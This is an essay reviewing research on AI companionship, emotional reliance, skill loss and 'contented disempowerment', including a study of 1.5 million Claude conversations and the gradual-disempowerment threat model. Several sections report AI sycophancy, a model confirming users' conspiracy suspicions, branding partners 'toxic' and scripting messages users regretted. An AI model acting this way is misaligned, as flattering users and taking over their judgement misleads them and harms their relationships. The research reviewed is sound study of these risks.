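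Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens with AI. They took Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download, and made five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warm versions produced jokes, simulated emotion and expressions of interest in the user. The 2,028 adults in the study each talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

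At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. The main measure of attachment, how sad people felt when a conversation ended, was 6 points higher with the warm versions. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. People who had talked to a warm version also scored about 6 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future.

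On average, people liked the warm versions less over time but became more attached to them. One weakness in this evidence for wanting is that most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and feeling sad at a parting is different from being unable to stay away. As a check, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did so. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single one, though the single conversations took place in a separate trial of 1,506 people.

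Over the month, people's ratings of liking and wanting the AI rose together for 45% of them and fell together for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. The warm versions produced one extra case of this last pattern for every 23 users, which implies a rate of about 25%, compared with 21% for the cold versions. Much of the pattern therefore had little to do with warmth, and some people would probably show it by chance because ratings fluctuate. The effect was larger for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, with one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who discussed politics with a cold version.

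Talking to a warm AI for four weeks did not measurably change people's emotional health (an effect of 0.00 standard deviations) or their loneliness and social ties (0.04). After the four weeks, people who discussed personal problems had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed British politics. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, so they seem to have missed a benefit that the politics group got, rather than been harmed.

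People preferred moderate warmth to either extreme. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the version people liked best, and that models are getting warmer every year. Companies that train models on ratings of single conversations would overestimate how much people will like a model's warmth a month later.

### How an agreeable AI changes the way people see their friends

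The proposed mechanism also requires people to lose interest in human company. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this, first by having 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (effect size 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26).

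They then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, who either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI conversations. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, an effect size of 0.20. The sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by people they knew, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This smaller gap accounted for about two fifths of their lower satisfaction. Ruth's friends may listen as well as they did before, but seem worse at it compared with an assistant that always takes her side.

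However, the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. After three weeks, the sycophantic AI had changed how people felt about human company but had not reduced how much of it they had. The comparison with a neutral AI isolates the effect of sycophancy, but does not show whether talking to a neutral AI is better or worse than talking to no AI.

People often prefer the style with this drawback. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. But a separate group, asked what kind of support they wanted, valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (effect size 0.77). This resembles the gap between what people choose in advance and what they choose in the moment, but different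 people answered the two questions, so the results don't show that anyone acted against their own plans.

### Two weeks without AI

All these trials gave people an AI to talk to. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) studied the effects of taking AI away from people who already relied on it. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and detected whether participants had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device.

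For 84% of these people, the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT was productivity rather than company, and a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes. Only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

The table compares the 14-day group with the one-day group, after allowing for where each started. The numbers are in standard deviations.

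| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Not measured |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 | Not measured |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14, possibly chance | Not measured |
| Emotional state | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Feeling competent | No clear difference | +0.18 |
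| Feeling autonomous | No clear difference | +0.18 |

In daily surveys, the 14-day group also reported interacting with more people, and the gap widened over the two weeks. They spent no less time working.

About 8% of the 14-day group's comments mentioned turning to people for help or conversation that participants would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Other participants said they had more free time or were more present in conversations. But 42% of the comments described little or no change in the participant's social life, and 9% described worse or mixed results.

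If this explanation is right, an assistant can make people lonelier even if they never treat it as a friend. Ruth might ask it how long to roast a chicken when she would once have rung her father, and lose the ten minutes of conversation that came with his answer. She would have no reason to notice the loss, because she never chose the assistant over her father's company. The reduction in loneliness was greater among people with older accounts, which fits the idea that these small replacements build up, but it did not vary with how much time people spent on AI each day.

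The effects are small, though, and the estimates are imprecise. The fall of 0.10 in loneliness is compatible with a true effect from about 0.01 to 0.19, and the later fall of 0.16 with one from about 0.03 to 0.30.

Participants also reported their own loneliness and social contact, and they knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks may want to believe that doing so helped. But if that were the whole explanation, the participants who gave up AI would probably have reported better moods too, and they did not.

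The comparison could also be misleading if the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed. By the end of the two weeks, about 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, perhaps because the bonus for giving up AI was $80 in the first group and less than $6 in the second. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. By the follow-up, only 442 of the original 625 people remained. Nearly a fifth of the people in the 14-day group who completed the two weeks had broken the rules at least once, which probably makes the measured effect smaller than the effect of giving up AI completely.

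The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The most attached users would have refused, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

The results conflict on whether people used AI less after their time away. Two weeks after getting AI back, the 14-day group reported using it considerably less than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not clearly differ between the two groups. The 14-day group may have misjudged their own use, or cut back too little for the records to show it. Their loneliness stayed lower, which would be odd if they had gone back to their old habits. Nobody measured whether they were still seeing more people.

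The rise in feelings of autonomy and competence is relevant to disempowerment because both concern how far people feel able to run their own lives. But the rise appeared only at the follow-up, and the autonomy result barely passed the researchers' test for statistical significance. Both results need to be confirmed in another trial.

### Surveys of people who use AI companions

Surveys can reach the committed companion users whom trials mostly miss, but they cannot easily separate cause from effect. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

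People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than other users. The gap was larger among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. Yet heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, so the purpose of use, or the kind of person who uses a chatbot for that purpose, matters more than the amount. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. The researchers note that unhappy people may seek out chatbots in the first place, and a single survey cannot support the headline on Stanford HAI's account that companions worsen loneliness.

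A follow-up study gives better evidence about cause and effect because it measured people twice. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up intensive use had slightly lower well-being. The link was mainly indirect, in that people who used chatbots more spent less time with others in person (a standardised association of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others felt worse. This indirect effect on well-being was only about −0.02. The study also measured chatbot use and human contact in the same follow-up survey, so a shrinking social life could have led to the chatbot use. More than 60% of the original sample had dropped out, and about a quarter of those who remained had stopped using Character.AI.

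Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year to look for effects in both directions. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, according to a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other, but so far the better measure supports only the link from feeling less connected to later chatbot use.

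### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Chatbots could easily meet Becker and Murphy's definition of addictive, which is broad enough to include jogging. Doctors use a stricter standard. The World Health Organization's diagnosis of gaming disorder involves impaired control, giving games priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm, usually for at least 12 months. There is no such diagnosis for chatbot use.

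Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that some people do have an addiction. They analysed 334 entries on the discussion site Reddit in which people described addictive use of chatbots, and identified three types:

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 entries), in which people become absorbed in stories and invented worlds.
- **Pseudosocial companionship** (86 entries), in which they become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner.
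- **Epistemic rabbit holes** (13 entries), in which they cannot stop asking questions.

The researchers attribute all three to what they call the "AI genie", the ability to get exactly what you want with almost no effort. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation with the chatbot, 32% described conflict with work, study or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. One person wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it."

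Critics who reviewed earlier studies question the idea of chatbot addiction because they found too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and reply with their Reddit entries. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, complains that some researchers deny the problem is real.

The Reddit entries show that some people suffer, but not how many. The researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and kept only posts by people who reported the problem in themselves, so descriptions of addiction symptoms are to be expected. Nobody examined the writers or checked how long their difficulties had lasted. The list of symptoms also omits tolerance, the need for more of something to get the same effect, although the theory of addiction the researchers use includes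 it.

Evidence from ordinary users gives little reason to call them addicted. After a week of daily conversations, participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence. Kirk and colleagues found that very warm versions of a chatbot put people off, whereas larger doses of an addictive drug usually deepen dependence. They think it may be more accurate to say that chatbots displace healthier activities. "Compulsive use" is a better term for people who repeatedly try to stop and fail, because it describes what they report without implying a diagnosis.

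### Where pleasure and considered interests part

The Reddit users who keep deleting and reinstalling an app come closest to the criterion for reliance that departs from considered interests. They have repeatedly tried and failed to resist the app, and they disapprove of how they use it. But they know they have a problem and complain about it publicly, so they are not contented.

Ibrahim's participants fit the scenario better. They liked the sycophantic AI, felt that it understood them, and became less satisfied with the people in their lives, apparently without linking this to the AI. They would probably want to know about this effect, but nobody told them about it and then asked whether they wanted to keep the AI, so we don't know what they would want on reflection. The ChatGPT users in Zhao's trial spent time away from it and felt less lonely as a result, but their records do not show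 that they then chose to use AI less.

The clearest benefit is immediate relief from loneliness and low mood. This could be worth having even if it doesn't last until the next day, as long as it doesn't replace something better. A housebound person with nobody to call would lose little by talking to an AI companion. The Character.AI survey gives some reason to doubt this, because companionship use was associated with lower well-being to a similar degree whether people had many close relationships or few. But the survey could not show how the loneliest users would have felt without the chatbot. A trial among isolated older people would be the best way to find out.

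## Handing over thinking and personal decisions

Most of the heavy ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks had been using it to get things done rather than for company. People who use an assistant this way hand over some of their thinking, such as doing a sum, debugging a program or deciding what to say to a sister. They usually get a good result that day, but if they also get worse at doing the task themselves, they have more reason to ask for help next time.

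Suppose Ruth needs 40 minutes to write a difficult letter alone and 5 minutes with the assistant, so it saves her 35 minutes. After a year without practice, she needs 60 minutes alone, and the assistant saves her 55. It is worth more to her only because she has got worse at writing letters. She may also lose confidence and start asking for help with letters she could still write well herself.

For this loop to work, help has to reduce practice, less practice has to reduce skill or confidence, and people who have lost either have to ask for more help. Even then, the loop could level off. For example, Ruth may write enough at work to stop her letters from getting worse.

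### Giving up sooner after ten minutes of help

In October 2026, Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* reported that people who get quick answers from AI are more likely to give up once it is taken away. The story draws on three randomised experiments involving 1,222 Americans, which Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

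In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the assistant disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

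The comparison was somewhat biased toward the group working alone, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed people who were bad at fractions from the group working alone, but not from the AI group, where they could copy the answers. A second experiment with 667 people fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the other group 77% (an effect size of −0.20), and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, 201 people were given reading-comprehension questions. Those who had lost the assistant answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others.

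All three experiments found that people did worse after having help. The evidence that they gave up sooner is weaker, because it comes from the flawed first experiment and the small third one.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this is limited evidence that hints are harmless. The few who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%. Ignoring it can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more motivated or more able to begin with, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated.

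Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up. Someone who has watched an AI finish a task in seconds may come to expect that speed, so doing the task alone seems like more work than before. And people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both would strengthen the loop. The people who stopped using AI for two weeks did feel more competent afterwards, which fits the second reason, though that result needs confirming. But Liu and colleagues tested people straight after taking the assistant away, so the effect might not have lasted until the next day. Losing a useful assistant without warning may also be discouraging in itself.

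*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles. People solved some puzzles alone, then some with AI help on request, then some alone again. They asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Neither study tested the last step of the loop by giving people the AI back to see whether those who had fallen behind relied on it more.

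### Learning to program with an assistant

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a trial for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. They asked 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years of experience, to complete two tasks using Trio, a set of programming tools that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the main concepts.

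The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 65% for the others, according to The Decoder. They finished the tasks in about 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the AI group spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

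The researchers watched recordings of everyone's screens and identified six ways of working with the assistant. Programmers who handed it the whole job finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Those who kept asking it to fix their errors took 31 minutes and scored only 24%. The highest scorers let it write the code and then worked to understand it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Only a handful of people used each pattern, and they chose it themselves, so the 86% may reflect the highest scorers' curiosity more than their method. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a current one would probably save much more time on the same tasks and leave programmers even fewer errors to learn from.

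Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Poitras and colleagues that is relevant to the last step of the loop. Over a semester, students who were weaker at programming were more likely to ask AI for help. This fits the loop, but weaker students would have good reason to ask for help even if AI had played no part in their weakness.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

Experienced doctors are a harder test because they already have the skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues, who looked at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the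 system was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The fall is large enough to matter to patients, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the season or differences between the patients in the two periods may have contributed.

A more recent Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same thing. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they no longer had it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

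| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in either group from before they had AI to after. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but the benefit then faded, which the researchers had not expected. This trial was not randomised either, and its margin of error includes a modest decline among the experienced doctors. Still, it was bigger than the Polish study and followed the same doctors for longer, so the Polish result looks more like a warning to investigate than an established effect.

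### When AI helps people learn

In experiments, people repeatedly do better while they have AI, but their later unaided ability is either unchanged or worse, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Much depends on how the assistant behaves. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. A version designed to tutor students prevented some of the harm.

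People who became better at working alone are harder to find. The closest result comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the programming-contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and used a pattern in their practice records as a sign of possible AI use. For most users, a stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill. But among newcomers who reached the ICPC, a leading university contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern performed better without AI.

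The study's explanation is that people have to show they can program without AI to reach the contest, so those who let AI replace their practice never get in. Those who do get in had used it to practise more effectively. AI may well have helped them, but they are an unusually able and motivated group, and a study of this kind can't show that AI caused the improvement.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups over short periods. AI companies' records cover millions of users but don't show what those users can do without help.

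### Which lost skills matter

People have always let skills go when a tool made them unnecessary. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sailors who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS. It doesn't count this as disempowering, because the sailors can still go where they want. It treats losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on their values.

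By this test, Ruth can forget how to phrase a birthday note without losing much, but if she can no longer tell whether her sister is angry or just tired, she has to take the assistant's word for it. Programmers face a similar problem if they can't read the code an AI has written. In a post about the coding trial, Anthropic notes that people will still need the skill to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work.

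Some skills are harder to classify. An adult with a calculator can do without fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters them can't go on to algebra. Persistence is even harder to do without, because people need it for almost everything they do. It would be a serious loss if ten minutes of AI help made people less persistent in general, but the experiments tested people only on more problems of the kind they had just been doing.

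### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that people were handing over their judgement as well as their work. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This is narrower than losing influence over one's life because it concerns one situation at a time.

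All three can happen in Ruth's quarrel with her sister over who should look after their father. The assistant might convince Ruth that her sister is avoiding him on purpose, when in fact her sister is ill. It might tell Ruth to put her own needs first, when she cares more about keeping the family together. Or it might write a cold reply that Ruth sends because she is tired, though she wanted to be kind.

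Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead someone astray. Doctors have this potential too, because patients depend on them both for treatment and for an understanding of their illness, but whether it causes harm depends on how the doctor uses it.

The researchers took a random sample of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used AI models to read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" would be mild, regularly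 asking what to do about significant decisions would be moderate, and handing over many decisions across different parts of life would be severe. The larger model also summarized groups of similar conversations.

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 other conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The larger model matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

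### How often people hand over their judgement

The study found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The table lists the other rates from Anthropic's summary of the study. Its last row shows how often transcripts contained signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
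|---|---|---|---|
| Mild potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that it happened | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) | None found | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

These averages combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Rates were also higher among people who seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it. In some of the conversations that showed the most dependence, users asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first".

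Conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

The exact severe rates deserve little confidence, though. They imply about 1,100 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs, which is 1% of those that passed the first screen. If the larger model gave a wrong severe rating to 1 in 100 of the conversations that passed, those mistakes could account for all 1,100, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule that out. The summaries do suggest that many of the cases are real. In a separate test, the first screen also wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential, which would make the rates too low.

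### Scripted messages and later regret

In the conversations with potential for distorted actions, Claude most often wrote complete scripts for the user. Some people asked it for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more in one conversation. Claude supplied the exact words, emojis and timing ("wait 3-4 hours"), and people came back for the next instruction. Many accepted the drafts with replies like "perfect". In other conversations, people asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave.

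These people asked Claude for verdicts and scripts without being pushed to, rarely objected to what they got, and kept asking. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, and Claude as going along with it. Ruth also gave up her agency voluntarily when she pasted in the quarrel with her sister.

One summary covers about 50 cases in which people regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, usually to a relative, a romantic interest or an ex-partner. Afterwards they wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Often the other person had rejected or blocked them. Regret over a bad result is weak evidence of a mistake, but the people who wrote "it wasn't me" also felt that they had let someone else speak for them, which they might have minded even if the message had worked.

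We can't tell from these cases how common such regret is, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify them. The cases would leave out people who sent a scripted message and were glad they did, as well as people who regretted it later but never told Claude.

People who had adopted false beliefs seldom regretted it. The summary of about 50 such cases describes users who came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, sometimes after Claude had answered their suspicions with "CONFIRMED". Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most kept their beliefs and thanked Claude with phrases like "you've opened my eyes".

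### Users liked these conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same distortion ratings to more than 560,000 Claude conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these conversations a thumbs-up. The share was higher among those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions.

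This is the most direct evidence from everyday use for the central idea of contented disempowerment. People brought their own problems to an ordinary product and approved of the exchanges most likely to replace their own judgement. In the experiments on flattery, people preferred an assistant that made them less willing to apologise, but researchers had set up those conversations.

Users no longer approved once they saw what had gone wrong. Conversations with signs that someone had acted against their own values scored well below average, though this is partly true by definition, since regret was one of the signs. Conversations in which people adopted false beliefs still scored above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

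Timing may explain part of the higher approval. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Conversations with potential for distortion also became more common, especially after May 2025, so a larger share of them came from months when ratings were higher overall. This could produce a gap of up to about four percentage points even if users didn't prefer such conversations.

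People also tend to leave ratings when a conversation has gone especially well or badly, so the rated conversations are unusual. Someone who has just received a firm verdict in their favour may be more inclined to leave a rating than someone who got a balanced answer. This also makes the rise over time hard to interpret. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues say they can't tell which.

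### Whether training rewards taking over

Companies can use such ratings to train assistants, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether this would encourage an assistant to take over people's decisions. They examined a preference model, a program that scores answers by predicting how much people would prefer them. The model had also been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers used AI to help write 360 invented conversations that would tempt an assistant to take over. They generated 32 possible replies to each, and another AI model judged which replies would take over. They then had the preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. As the sets grew, the share of picks that would take over should rise if the preference model rewarded taking over and fall if it discouraged it. The share hardly changed.

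So this preference model did not favour the behaviour that Claude's users seemed to like. That is somewhat reassuring, but it also means training with the model would do little to reduce the behaviour.

One example from the test shows how hard it is to judge such replies. An exhausted user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies tell the user to eat and then go back to the report. The first gives firm instructions, including a 45-minute timer. The second says that the user knows their own body best and asks what sounds doable. The AI judge counted only the first as disempowering. The preference model scored the first 0.84 and the second −0.14.

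Many tired people would prefer the first reply, and it is hard to see what they would lose. Sharma and colleagues admit that their judge sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "but you know best", so some replies count as taking over only because of their tone.

### Satisfied deference

The higher ratings might simply mean that people like handing over decisions and are right to. Sharma and colleagues say their findings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer" and that deferring to someone is not a problem in itself. A person who regularly asks a wise friend what to do would also score highly for potential distortion and be pleased with the friend.

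Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that doing so does not improve their well-being. This counts against the idea that users are pleased because the advice serves them well. But it doesn't show that deferring to AI harms them, and people may value being spared a decision even if they are no happier a few weeks later.

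Nobody has shown the people who gave Claude a thumbs-up what thinking and decisions they had handed over, then asked whether they wanted to continue. The ratings therefore don't show whether these people were content to defer to Claude or hadn't noticed what they had lost.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, using its own models as judges, and had an interest in finding low rates. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, worked elsewhere and had a different interest, since they had helped Kulveit write about the danger of gradual disempowerment. The team published its instructions to the models so that others could repeat the analysis on other assistants. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often choose the questions behind the analyses they publish, and in a pilot programme it has let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude data.

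Outsiders who looked at one conversation at a time would still miss cases like Ruth's. They would rate her request for a birthday note "none" and most of her questions about how to spend an evening "mild" at worst, and only the quarrel with her sister might reach "moderate". Over three years she could hand over most of her letters and many of her decisions in hundreds of conversations, and hardly any of those conversations would add to the rates in the table.

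## From individual reliance to a society that cannot change course

If ten million people came to rely on an assistant as much as Ruth does, they would write fewer letters and make fewer decisions alone, but they would still go to work, pay taxes and vote, so employers and governments would still have to take some notice of them. Their reliance would become a catastrophe only if the institutions they live under also stopped serving them and they could no longer do anything about it.

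*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this could happen. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people make them, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, and partly because institutions can't run without people. A shop sells Ruth coffee because she has wages to spend, and she has wages because an employer needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour.

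Governments have also needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to restrain governments, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

The paper's main real-world comparison is with rentier states, countries whose governments are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on their citizens. These governments can become less answerable to the public, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one despite its large oil revenue, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk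 of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of the paper but doubts that taxes matter much. He thinks rulers show restraint mainly because people can stop working or rebel, and that AI would weaken both threats.

### What happens when institutions need people less

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become good enough to do the other work as well. A firm that keeps people checking every decision would then lose business to one that doesn't. Firms can also copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a person takes years to train, and employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules. Expectations alone could speed this up. If people expect AI to do translators' jobs soon, firms stop training translators and students stop studying languages, so in a few years firms have little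 choice but to use AI.

The paper distinguishes absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because the economy no longer produces much for them. In relative disempowerment, they stay well off, perhaps through shares or state payments, but their influence over the economy shrinks. Contented disempowerment resembles the relative kind, since people who struggle to afford food are unlikely to be content.

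Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produce and spread much of what people read, watch and believe, this constraint weakens. People have good reasons to let this happen. Most can't get unlimited patience and affection from other people, and AI can supply a version of both. Those who would rather not use AI may be unable to take part in some conversations or entertainment without it, much as people need lawyers to deal with the courts.

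A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing and defence would depend less on its citizens' taxes and cooperation. It could also use surveillance to stop protests before they started. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that these parts of society would keep one another in check. One part's influence over another can spread harm as easily as prevent it. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to sway governments and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. Suppose Ruth loses her job to AI and the government pays her a comfortable income. She can still buy coffee, but she now relies on a government that no longer needs her work or taxes.

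Not every step in this account needs people to like what is happening:

| Step | What drives it | Do people have to like it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers and managers with AI | Competition with other firms | No |
| Firms and students stop investing in skills that AI may soon have | Expectations about AI | No |
| People turn to AI for affection, advice and entertainment | Pleasant services that are always available | Yes |
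| Reluctant people start using AI because others do | The cost of being left out | No |
| Governments automate offices, police and armies | Rivalry with other states, savings and tighter control | No |
| Voters let these changes continue | Satisfaction, or having no effective way to object | No, but it helps |

Competition alone could drive most of the process. Contentment would matter mainly because it removes opposition. People who hated the changes would try to stop them, though they might still fail.

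### Traps that people would pay to escape

People can also get stuck using a product because others use it, even though they would be happier if it didn't exist. Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) call this a product market trap.

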